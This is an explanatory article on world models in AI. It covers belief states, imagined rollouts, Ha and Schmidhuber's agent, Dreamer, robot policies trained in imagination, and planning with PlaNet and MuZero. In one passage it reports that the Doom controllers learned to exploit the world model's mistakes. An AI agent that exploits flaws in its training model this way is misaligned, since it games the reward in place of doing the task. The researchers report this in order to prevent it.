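# World models: how AI agents plan in imagined environments, and how far the results can be trusted

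## What a world model is and how an agent uses one

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions. An agent can use it to try out an action before taking it in reality, much as a chess player thinks through a sequence of moves before touching a piece. Researchers build world models for robots, driverless cars and game-playing programs, and more recently for software agents that work in a web browser or at a command line. Much of the appeal is practical because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out, learning by trial and error on real machinery is slow and breaks things, and real situations rarely reset to the same starting point. However, an agent that plans with a world model acts on predictions that can be wrong.

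### States, rewards and what the agent cannot see

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the results of its own behaviour. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a program or a person, and the environment is what it acts on. The state is the complete description of the environment at one moment, including every position, speed and hidden file. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation.

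Suppose a robot cart has to carry a crate to a loading bay. Each second on the way costs one point, delivery earns ten, and hitting a forklift costs fifty. A cart that looked only at the next second's reward would have no reason to set off, so designers make later rewards count too, at a discount. A discount factor g, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward one step away by g, a reward two steps away by g², and so on. The value of a state or a policy is the total reward expected from it on these terms, which Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, write as a sum:

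value = expected (r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + …)

The weights 1, g, g² and so on add up to 1/(1−g), which is roughly the agent's effective horizon. This is about 10 steps when g is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Events far beyond that horizon barely affect the agent's choices.

Agents almost never have access to the state itself. They get observations, such as camera images or lines of text, which can miss something important. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the command line. Deleting the file report.txt may print nothing, but it changes the state, and a later attempt to read the file should fail. An agent that reacted only to its latest observation would have no record of the deletion, so it needs an internal state that keeps track of what happened earlier.

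In principle, the remedy is for the agent to maintain a belief state, which gives a probability for every state the environment might be in, based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. Zhu describes the standard method, which updates the belief state in two steps. The agent first uses the environment's dynamics to predict the new probabilities from the old ones. It then applies Bayes' rule to reweight them by how likely the new observation would be in each possible state. Suppose the cart's camera saw a forklift pass behind a shelf, and the first step gives a 60% probability that the forklift is still there and a 40% probability that it has left by the far end. The cart's microphone now picks up no engine noise. If the chance of silence is 20% with the forklift there and 90% with it gone, multiplying each by its prior probability gives 0.12 and 0.36. The probability that the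 forklift is still there therefore falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.36), or 25%.

Nobody can compute that sum over every possible state of a warehouse, so most world models use a neural network to compress the history into a latent state, a compact internal code for the present situation. The code's usefulness depends on what information it keeps. Zhu describes the extreme case of an encoder that always outputs the same constant, which makes the next latent state perfectly predictable but the model useless. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns of a subtler failure, in which two histories are equivalent for predicting reward but differ in the one fact that determines whether an action is safe.

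### The definition, and one imagined rollout

As a formula, a world model is a learned estimate of

p(next state, reward | state, action)

that is, the probability of each possible next state and reward, given the present state and an action under consideration. In most systems the latent state stands in for the true one. Wang and colleagues add further outputs, among them a safety cost, which is a signal separate from reward that counts harmful events such as collisions.

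The simplest world model is a linear equation: next state = A × state + B × action + noise. Engineers record how a machine moves and fit A and B by least squares, a practice called system identification. Neural world models also predict what happens next, but with a far more flexible function. Developers collect histories, the actions that followed them and the resulting outcomes, then train the network to give those outcomes a high probability.

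Running the model forward under chosen actions produces an imagined rollout. Take the cart again, with the plan "forward, forward, turn into the bay". In words (a real latent state is a list of numbers) one rollout might go like this:

1. The model takes the present latent state and the action "forward". It returns a state in which the cart is a metre further on and the forklift, in this particular draw, is still behind the shelf. Predicted reward: −1.
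2. The model takes that predicted state, with no new camera image, and "forward" again. The cart is now level with the gap and the forklift is pulling out. Predicted reward: −1.
3. The model takes the second predicted state and "turn". The two collide. Predicted reward: −50.

With g at 0.9, the rollout scores −1 − 0.9 − 40.5 = −42.4. In a second rollout of the same plan, the forklift has gone and the cart makes the delivery, scoring −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. If the forklift is there a quarter of the time, and always pulls out when it is, the plan averages about −6. Standing still for three seconds scores −2.7, so the cart can determine before moving that it does better to wait. From the second step on, however, the model's input is its own earlier output, so an early mistake affects every later prediction.

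### Neighbouring things

A hand-built simulator also predicts the result of an action, but people wrote its rules. Wang and colleagues think this difference matters for trust, because a physics simulator can come with explicit statements of where its equations hold, whereas the reliability of a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises. A learned simulator that predicts the consequences of decisions is also a world model, though it is usually less dependable than a hand-built simulator. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) lists gaps in how precisely users can control learned models, how much state information the models return and how far anyone can verify their output. A digital twin is narrower than a world model because it replicates one particular machine or process, and engineers keep it synchronised with the original. A world model may apply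 patterns learned from one machine to another.

Video generators that don't take actions as input fall outside the definition. Xing and colleagues place OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo in this group because each produces a fixed sequence, with no way to see what would follow from a different action. Zhu explains that such a predictor is a problem for an agent because it averages over whatever behaviour its training data contained. A model trained on dashcam footage, for example, would learn that cars stop at red lights, because drivers brake, but it would be little help in predicting what happens if a particular driver doesn't. An agent can still use passive video if a second model learns to infer which action links two successive frames, and so turns a predicted video into commands. However, some of the predicted transitions may be impossible to produce with any available action.

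A policy runs the other way. It maps a situation to an action, while a world model maps a situation and an action to a result. Probability theory ties the two together, because the chance of a particular action and its outcome is the product of both:

p(action, next observation | history) = p(action | history) × p(next observation | history, action)

The first factor on the right is the policy and the second is the world model. They are different functions but need not be separate pieces of software. Recent "world-action models" learn both in one network, and Zhu reports that one of them, Fast-WAM, performs competitively at choosing actions without generating future frames at run time. Wang and colleagues would still distinguish the two functions within a single network, because a robot that does something dangerous may have predicted badly or chosen badly from good predictions, and the two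 faults need different repairs.

### Two hard cases

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a video model that generates an explorable scene frame by frame as a person steers with a keyboard. It takes an action and predicts what comes next, which is the core of the definition of a world model. It doesn't output a reward, but a separate model can score the frames. Whether it represents the state of the scene is harder to settle. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, classes Genie 3 as a renderer, a system that produces what a viewer would see without an explicit grasp of three-dimensional structure. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, also places it among models that predict at the level of images, but gives it more credit because it supports interactive rollouts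 and the training of agents. It seems fair to call it a minimal world model. Its usefulness depends on whether pressing a different key from the same moment changes the future in the way it should. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) applies the same test to robot models, because predicted futures that look right but do not follow from the action are of limited value for control.

The other case is a language model asked what a command would do. Zhu's account of next-word prediction explains how this works. In a transcript that alternates commands and outputs, a model acts as a policy when it predicts the next command and as a world model when it predicts a command's output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes language models deliberately trained as world models on more than ten million recorded interactions across seven kinds of environment, including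 terminals, web pages and Android phones. Given a Python script, such a model may work out how much memory the script needs and predict the out-of-memory error that running it would produce.

Such a model therefore counts as a world model, even though it predicts observations rather than the state behind them. The deleted report.txt shows why that is risky. Long and colleagues address this by having the simulator keep a written record. For every command, the simulator proposes the text to display and a list of lasting changes, and a separate program checks the changes before committing them. In their tests, actions that an agent chose inside this simulation remained valid in the real environment more often than with ordinary prompting.

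*MLE-World* (2026) tests a language model that predicts the terminal output of machine-learning programs without running them. Its predictions agreed with the real output 59.4% of the time, and 62.8% when the developers had it predict additional structured fields. This is much better than guessing, but not accurate enough to replace running the program. Zhu warns that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long interactions.

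### Three uses

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent can use a world model to make a decision, and each exposes the agent to the model's errors at a different time.

An agent that plans at decision time compares imagined rollouts just before acting, then takes the first action of the best one. The cart did this when it waited, and DeepMind's MuZero does it in board games and video games. The agent keeps using the model for as long as it operates, so a bad prediction can immediately produce a bad action, but each new observation gives the agent a chance to revise its plan.

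Learning in imagination means training a policy on imagined rollouts instead of real experience. The trained policy may never use the model again, but Wang and colleagues note that it can still retain the model's biases, as a pilot trained in a faulty flight simulator might keep a habit that only the simulator rewarded.

The third use is evaluating other agents, with the world model serving as the test environment. For example, developers can place an agent inside a world generated by a system such as Genie. How far a good result can be trusted depends on whether the generated situations cover those the agent will meet, and whether the evaluator is independent enough not to share the agent's blind spots.

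### Where the idea came from, and what people now mean by it

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds carry "small-scale models" of reality and use them to test an action before taking it. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990, using recurrent neural networks (networks that keep a memory from step to step) whose predictions helped train an agent. Richard Sutton's Dyna, published in 1990 and 1991, combined acting, learning a model and planning in one loop. The agent used real experience to improve its model and simulated experience from that model to improve its behaviour. The term became widely known after David Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents inside a learned model in 2018.

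Since then the term has spread well beyond that tradition. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of research object now called world models, from compact models for control to video predictors and engines for producing synthetic training data. They attribute much of the confusion to two readings of the term. The narrow reading requires a world model to predict what would happen if the agent took particular actions, and how good that would be, while the broad reading includes any model that generates future states. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), finds no universally accepted definition and suggests calling models in the narrow sense "predictive world models" and systems that produce realistic sensory data, without necessarily allowing control, "generative world simulators".

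Li, who founded the company World Labs, calls the term "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". Her essay classifies systems by their output. Renderers produce images for people to view, simulators produce state with geometry and physics that a program can work on, and planners produce actions. She considers simulators the most consequential because both images and actions can be derived from an accurate representation of structure, whereas a system that can only render or only plan provides neither of the other two outputs. The scheme is useful for describing products, but a planner in Li's sense may be only a policy. The Shanghai team also objects that the scheme classifies outputs without specifying what the internal model is or how to build it.

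Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, uses something close to the narrow definition. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes him from a podcast interview: "World model is quickly becoming a buzzword." He defines it as whatever lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in an April 2026 lecture that almost none of today's agentic systems can do this, and that acting without this ability might be dangerous. His definition is hard to fault, but his claim about current systems looks too sweeping for language models in text environments, where Qwen-AgentWorld and similar models do predict the results of commands, if imperfectly.

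LeCun's views on how to build a world model are more contested. He wants models to predict abstract codes instead of pixels, on the grounds that redrawing every detail wastes capacity. The Shanghai team agrees that perfect images are the wrong goal, but values reconstruction as a check on what the compressed code has lost. Xing and colleagues also object to how LeCun's school would use the model. The school favours planning at decision time because it thinks reinforcement learning takes too many trials. Xing's group would rather let agents practise inside the model, where trials are easy to run.

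People can use world models without settling these disputes, but the loose vocabulary causes a problem that Yu and colleagues identify in their survey of how researchers test these systems. Researchers sometimes show that a model makes convincing video and then treat this as evidence that an agent could plan with it. An agent can fail to plan well with a model that makes convincing video, yet succeed with one that produces no images at all.

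## Learning behaviour from imagined experience

The basic method for learning in imagination has changed little since 2018, but the world models have grown from a few million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to about two billion. Researchers now use them to train humanoid robots as well as game-playing programs.

### The 2018 agent

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper, *World Models*, divides the agent into three networks. The authors first tried the design on a car-racing game viewed from above, in which the agent steers, accelerates and brakes on a randomly generated track and scores by covering the track quickly. They built the agent in four steps:

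1. A program that chose actions at random played the game 10,000 times while the researchers recorded every frame and action.
2. An encoder learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers, from which a decoder could roughly redraw it.
3. A recurrent network learned to predict the next 32-number code from the present code, the action and its own memory of earlier steps. It outputs a probability distribution over codes, so it can represent several possible futures.
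4. A controller learned to turn the present code and the recurrent network's memory into an action.

Each of the controller's three outputs is a weighted sum of the 32 code numbers and 256 memory numbers, plus a constant, so the controller has only 3 × 289 = 867 parameters. The encoder and decoder have 4.3 million between them, and the recurrent network has about 420,000. Because the controller is so small, the researchers could train it with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries a batch of slightly different controllers, scores each by its total reward, and generates the next batch around the best ones. The algorithm needs only the total reward, so the researchers didn't have to work out which steering decisions earned it.

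The finished agent averaged 906 ± 21 over 100 tracks, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. The best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 838. When the controller received only the code for the current frame, without the recurrent network's memory, it scored 632 ± 251 and wobbled on sharp corners. A network trained to predict what comes next therefore holds information that helps with driving. However, the controller evolved in the real game and used the world model only as a source of inputs, so it wasn't yet learning in imagination.

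The second experiment did take place in imagination. It used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the agent tries to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. This time the recurrent network also predicted whether the agent would die at the next step, so it could replace the game entirely during training. A controller with 1,088 parameters evolved on sequences of predicted codes rather than images. It survived about 900 steps in the model. In the real game it averaged 1,092 ± 556, compared with 820 for the leaderboard's best entry and 210 for random play.

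The agent did better in the real game than in the model because Ha and Schmidhuber had made the model more random, which made imagined fireballs harder to dodge. They did this because controllers trained with less randomness learned to exploit the model's mistakes. Survival also varied so much from game to game (± 556) that the agent wasn't dependable, even though its average was well above the threshold.

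Recordings of random play were enough because both games are simple. In harder environments, an agent reaches some situations only after it has gained some skill, and it can't learn anything useful about them from a model trained without data on those situations. The paper therefore proposes a loop like Dyna's, in which each improved controller collects the recordings used to train the next version of the model.

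### Dreamer: a critic that looks past the end of the rollout

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and collaborators have developed since 2019, run this loop continuously. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, whose latent state has two parts. One part, h, is a memory that the network computes from the previous latent state and action. The other, z, is a random sample that represents whatever the memory leaves open. In the case of the warehouse cart, h might record that a forklift went behind the shelf, and z might settle whether it has now come out. The model has two ways to produce z:

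- encoder: z drawn from q(z | h, new image)
- dynamics predictor: z drawn from p(z | h)

During real experience, the encoder uses each new image to produce the latent state. In imagination there are no new images, so the dynamics predictor predicts the state instead. Training reduces the difference between the encoder's and the predictor's distributions over latent states, so that predicted states resemble those the encoder would have produced. It also requires the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. To stop the encoder from making its codes predictable but useless, training pushes the encoder much less strongly than the predictor to reduce the difference, and stops pushing both once the difference is small.

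Two further networks learn the behaviour. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of a latent state. Each imagined rollout starts from a latent state taken from recorded experience and runs for 16 steps. At each step, the actor chooses an action and the world model predicts the result. The discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, so the critic has to estimate the rewards that come after step 16.

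Dreamer combines imagined rewards and the critic's estimates in a quantity called the lambda-return:

R = r + g·c·[(1 − λ)·v′ + λ·R′]

Here r is the predicted reward for the step, g is the discount factor, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The term v′ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and R′ is the lambda-return from that state. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of v′ and R′. At the end of the rollout there is no further return, so the critic's estimate replaces R′.

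Suppose the cart imagines two steps forward, each costing one point, and the rollout stops just before it delivers the crate. The critic values the final state at 10, because one more action would complete the delivery, and the middle state at 6. With g = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the calculation runs backwards:

- Return from the middle state: −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 8
- Return from the starting state: −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8) = 5.3

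If λ were 0, the starting state would get −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, which depends heavily on the critic's low estimate for the middle state. If λ were 1, it would get −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, which depends on the imagined rewards up to the end of the rollout instead of that estimate. Intermediate values limit the effect of errors in either the critic's estimates or the imagined rewards.

The critic then adjusts its estimates towards these returns, for example from 6 towards 8 for the middle state. If the critic had valued the starting state at 4, the imagined return would be 1.3 points higher than expected, and the actor would become more likely to choose "forward" there. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without planning ahead.

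DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks using a single set of settings. Its best-known result is in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools in an open world. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game without human recordings or a curriculum of easier tasks. Every agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, training on one GPU for nine days. OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, learned from recordings of human players and trained on 720 GPUs for nine days.

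### Dreamer 4: no practice in the real game

Those 100 million steps amount to about 1,400 hours of live play. This is acceptable in a game, but few people would let a half-trained robot make mistakes for that long. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learns entirely from a fixed set of recordings and enters the game only when the researchers test it. A large transformer, the type of network behind language models, replaces the recurrent state-space model, which ran efficiently but was hard to scale up to varied data.

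Training has three phases:

1. **World-model pretraining.** One network learns to compress video frames. A second learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. Video without any record of actions is also useful here.
2. **Agent fine-tuning.** The researchers add a task label, such as "mine iron ore". The network learns to predict which action the human player took and what reward followed, which produces a policy that imitates people and a model of the reward.
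3. **Imagination training.** Starting from recorded moments, the policy acts inside the world model. A value estimator, which plays the critic's part, learns from lambda-returns as before. The policy makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour. The world model itself stays fixed.

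The third phase requires a model that generates frames quickly. Dreamer 4 uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an image. This typically takes 64 or more passes through the network, but Dreamer 4 needs only four. The network receives the step size as an input, and during training it learns to make one large step end up where two half-sized steps would have. On each pass it predicts the finished frame, and the noisy version moves part of the way towards that prediction. It moves a quarter of the way on the first pass, then a third of the remaining distance, then half, then all of it.

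When the researchers cut an ordinary diffusion model from 64 passes to four, it ran eleven times faster, but its score on a standard measure of video error rose from 306 to 875. Training the network to take step size into account brought the error down to 329. Further changes, including penalising errors in the predicted frame itself so that small flaws would not build up, reduced it to 57 in the finished model. That model generates about 21 frames a second on one GPU, roughly the speed of the game.

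Hafner and colleagues also prevent task information from influencing the predicted future. The part of the network that chooses actions can use both the frames and the task label, but the part that predicts frames has no access to the label. Many of the fine-tuning recordings show players succeeding at the labelled task, so a world model that could use the label "mine diamond" might learn that a diamond tends to appear whenever that is the goal, whatever the player does. The policy would then get credit in imagination for actions that achieve nothing. They train the frame predictor without the recordings they selected for success, because these would make its predictions too optimistic.

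They tested the agent on the "offline diamond challenge". The training data is 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by contractors, with every mouse and keyboard action recorded. At test time the agent starts in a random world with no items and has 60 minutes to find a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes on average, or about 24,000 actions. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which each agent obtained each item.

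| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned on early-game play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, trained from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from Dreamer 4's world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 with imagination training | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without live practice, but it did so unreliably, with seven in 1,000 attempts. The other columns are more informative about the method. Starting from the world model, without imagined practice, raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%. Imagination training then raised it to 29.0% and cut the average time from 17 minutes to about 13. It made almost no difference for the stone pickaxe, which the imitating agent already obtained nine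 times out of ten. Much of Dreamer 4's advantage therefore came from learning to predict the game, while imagined practice helped most with the later and harder items. The agent also had strategic help from a fixed list that gave it the subtasks in order, from "mine log" to "mine diamond".

Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth of the data behind VPT, which learned from 270,000 hours of web video. It may also need far fewer records of actions than the contractors supplied. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only 100 of those hours. On two measures of image similarity, it gained 85% and 100% of the benefit of a complete record of actions. This could matter a great deal for robots, because video of the physical world is far more plentiful than recordings of robot commands.

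The model is still an imperfect copy of Minecraft. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 set tasks, compared with five in the best rival model. But the Minecraft model retains only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### From imagined practice to real robots

Hafner and colleagues also trained their model on robot video, but did not run a trained policy on a robot. In 2026, several groups trained policies with other world models and ran those policies on robots. Most began with a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The network first learns by imitating demonstrations, and the researchers then try to improve it through imagined practice.

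*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of this method. The policy makes eight attempts from the same camera image, each lasting up to 40 steps in a video world model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o classifies each generated video as a success or a failure. Training then makes the actions from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely, provided the eight include both.

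The researchers ran the resulting policy on a real robot arm, 50 times per task. The success rate for putting a toy eggplant into a blue sink rose from 4% to 72%, and for putting it into a yellow basket from 8% to 78%. The rate for opening a drawer rose from 40% to 58%, and the rate for closing one stayed at 62%. The 18-fold improvement the paper claims comes from the blue sink task, where the starting policy almost never succeeded. Averaged over the four tasks, success rose from about 29% to 68%. Training in a conventional simulator reached 45%, even though that simulator contained copies of the test scenes, while the imagined training did not include the test tasks.

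Trial and error in the real world is riskier for a humanoid robot, which can fall over. In *WEVO*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid on three tasks that combine walking with handling objects, such as fetching a bottle and carrying it to a basket on the floor. A physics simulator calculates how the robot's body moves, and a video world model predicts what the robot's camera would then show, including how objects respond. Another network estimates how far the task has progressed and rewards each advance. The policy practised in 480 imagined episodes per task, all starting from real camera images. Its average success rate on the real robot rose from 23.3% to 75.0%.

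Each single-task figure comes from 20 real trials and one training run, so gaps of five or ten points between methods may be chance. A rise from 23% to 75% is almost certainly not due to chance. The paper also reports a result of 48.3% for "real robot RL", but that policy learned from the same 20 recorded attempts per task that the researchers had used to adapt the world model, not from live practice on the robot. The comparison shows that training in a world model can get more out of a few recordings than training on them directly. How imagined practice would compare with an equal amount of live practice remains unknown.

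Chen and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on how the policy practises. When they generated all 480 episodes in advance with the starting policy, success reached only 58.3%, because the episodes became less relevant as the policy changed. When they rewarded only completed tasks, success reached 45.0%. Practice in a conventional simulator reduced success to 10%, probably because the policy adapted to visual details that differ from reality.

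*WorldSample* (2026) comes closer to a test against live practice. It adds imagined experience to a robot's real attempts and compares the result with HIL-SERL, in which the robot practises for real while people step in to correct it. Both methods used the same demonstrations and the same rules for human help. Average success over five tasks was 82% with imagined experience and 56% without it. On the hardest task, the rates were 42% and 10%, respectively.

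Long tasks are difficult because errors accumulate during a rollout. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing phone packaging into four stages and starting short rollouts from recorded images of each one. The policy can then practise the last stage without the model imagining the first three. The method also keeps the policy's random exploratory movements smooth, because jerky movements make the model's predictions worse. Success at the complete task on a real robot rose from 30% to 75%.

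*Achieve What You Imagined* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a policy without a separate judge of success. The method starts with a world-action model, whose predicted video often shows the task succeeding when its commands would fail. A second world model predicts what the commands would actually do, and the policy's reward increases as this prediction gets closer to the first video and to an image of the finished task. On four real tasks with a robot arm, average success rose from 43.4% to 75.1% without further practice on the robot.

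How well a policy performs also depends on the world model it practises with. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two policies had the same starting point and training budget but practised with different models. The policy whose model followed commands more faithfully scored 12 to 24 percentage points higher on four real tasks.

### What imagined practice saves, and what it costs

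The most obvious benefit of learning from imagined experience is that agents need fewer real trials. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that the main obstacle to better agents in many fields is now that acting is slow, risky or expensive. A single action, such as training a machine-learning model, can take days, and validating a scientific result can take months. Some actions are also too dangerous to practise. An agent learning to use a computer through someone's live account, for example, could move money or do something irreversible.

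Slow feedback also disrupts learning. While an agent waits for the result of an action, its policy continues to change, so the result comes from an outdated policy. Standard algorithms correct for this by weighting each result by the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the probability grows by 10% with every update, the weight after 20 updates is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and a few old results can dominate the learning. A world model avoids the delay by providing quick feedback.

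Whether imagined practice saves time depends on the model. DreamerV3 predicts compact codes and runs on one GPU, but models that generate video are slow. For each humanoid task, Chen and colleagues spent 17 hours adapting the world model, then about 12 hours on eight high-end GPUs running 480 imagined episodes. Generating video took three quarters of those 12 hours.

For comparison, in *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a robot practise on real objects, with an AI model choosing the tasks and judging the results. One run completed 456 episodes in six hours, and average success across eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. The robots and tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but imagined practice was clearly not faster here. Its advantages were that it avoided wear on the robot, needed no attendant, and could be scaled up by renting more GPUs, which is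 easier than buying more robots. In the real-world run, people had to restore the scene 30 times in six hours.

Imagined practice still depends on real data. Chen and colleagues started from a model trained on real recordings of the same type of robot, then added simulated play and 20 real attempts per task. Sharma and colleagues report that their model fails if the starting image is too unlike its training data, and that GPT-4o sometimes misjudges whether an attempt succeeded. Practice can also be too narrow. When they trained the policy on a single test scene, it closed the drawer every time but generally got worse at other tasks. They warn that a policy may come to depend on physics that exists only in the generated video, and call for rigorous checks before anyone uses such policies where safety is critical.

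Yang proposes that agents do most of their practice in the world model and use the real world occasionally, to collect data and check results. The real attempts can then improve the model as well as the agent. Sharma and colleagues tried this with about 100 real recordings per task, and success at closing the drawer rose to 95%. Such updates may have to continue as long as the policy is learning. Zhou and colleagues explain that as a policy improves, it begins to act in ways the model's training data doesn't cover, which makes the model's predictions less reliable.

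## Choosing an action by comparing imagined futures

An agent can also do without a trained policy and consult its world model afresh before every action. The warehouse cart did this when it compared driving into the bay with standing still. Engineers call the procedure model-predictive control, and it runs in a loop:

1. Propose a set of action sequences of equal length.
2. Run the world model forward under each one to produce an imagined rollout.
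3. Score the rollouts, for example by adding up their predicted rewards.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe what actually happened and return to step 1.

The agent throws away the rest of the plan because it will have a new observation by the time the second action is due. It can then plan from where it is instead of from where the model predicted it would be.

### Searching with the cross-entropy method

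Proposing good action sequences is the hard part. A robot arm may need seven numbers per action (three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper), so a ten-step plan contains 70 numbers. Trying only ten values for each number would mean scoring 10⁷⁰ plans. Many planners instead use the cross-entropy method, which samples plans at random, keeps the best few, then samples again near those.

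Suppose the loading bay is 4 metres ahead of the cart and 1 metre to its left. A plan has two actions, driving some distance forward and then some distance left. Its score is the predicted miss in metres, with the forward and sideways errors added together. The planner isn't given the right distances and can only use the model to predict where each plan would end. It starts with an average plan of (2, 2) and a spread of 2 metres in each distance, samples five plans per round and keeps the best two.

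| Round 1 plan | Predicted miss | Round 2 plan | Predicted miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 5 | (3.0, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| **(3, 0)** | **2** | **(4.2, 0.8)** | **0.4** |
| **(4, 3)** | **2** | (3.4, 3.0) | 2.6 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | **(3.8, 1.6)** | **0.8** |
| (2, 4) | 5 | (3.5, 0.0) | 1.5 |

The best two plans in round 1 average (3.5, 1.5). Their forward distances are close, so the spread of the forward distance shrinks to 0.5, while the spread of the leftward distance only falls to 1.5. Round 2 samples from this narrower range, and its best two plans average (4.0, 1.2), a miss of 0.2 metres. The cart now drives forward 4 metres and takes a new camera image. If its wheels slip and it stops at 3.7 metres, the next plan starts from there.

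Averaging good plans can produce a bad one. If a forklift blocks the way, one good plan may pass it on the left and another on the right, and their average runs straight into it. One remedy, used in *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is to score the average as well and carry out the best plan found in any round.

### PlaNet: planning from camera images

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes PlaNet, an agent that made this kind of planning work on fairly difficult control tasks using only images as input. The paper also introduced the recurrent state-space model that the Dreamer agents later used. PlaNet has no policy network. At each decision, it samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, refits the sampling distribution to the best 100, and does this for ten rounds, making 120,000 one-step predictions before it acts.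 This is practical because PlaNet predicts latent states and rewards without generating images, which it needs to do only in training.

The researchers tested PlaNet on six simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk and catching a ball in a cup, each with a maximum score of 1,000. After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet averaged about 816. D4PG, a strong algorithm that trains a policy without a world model, did slightly better, averaging 881, but it used 100 times as many episodes.

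Hafner and colleagues also ran the same planner with the true simulator in place of the learned model, and it averaged 880. Errors in the model therefore lowered PlaNet's average score by roughly 64 points. On one task, spinning an object with a robotic finger, PlaNet scored 700, the planner with the true simulator 825, and D4PG 985. The planner scored below D4PG even with perfect predictions, so the search itself must have been a limit, probably because PlaNet doesn't count any reward after the twelfth step of a plan. The researchers suggest adding a learned estimate of value to account for those later rewards.

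### MuZero: tree search without pictures

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which plans with three learned functions. The first turns recent observations into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action, and returns the next latent state and a reward. The third takes a latent state and returns a probability for each action (the policy) and an estimate of future reward (the value).

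Training only requires the predicted rewards, values and policies to be right. The latent state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen, or correspond to the true state in a way a person could recognise (researchers call this value equivalence). MuZero also searches without being given the game's rules. It gets a list of the legal moves in the current position, but deeper in the search it relies on having learned that illegal moves never occur.

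Sampling whole sequences at random would suit chess badly, because a plan is only as good as its answer to the opponent's best reply. MuZero therefore grows a tree of possible futures, one new state at a time. Each simulation starts at the present state and follows the action with the highest score, then does the same in the state it reaches, until it comes to an action that it hasn't tried. Leaving out a term that barely matters in searches of this size, the score is

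score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found behind the action so far (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all actions from that state.

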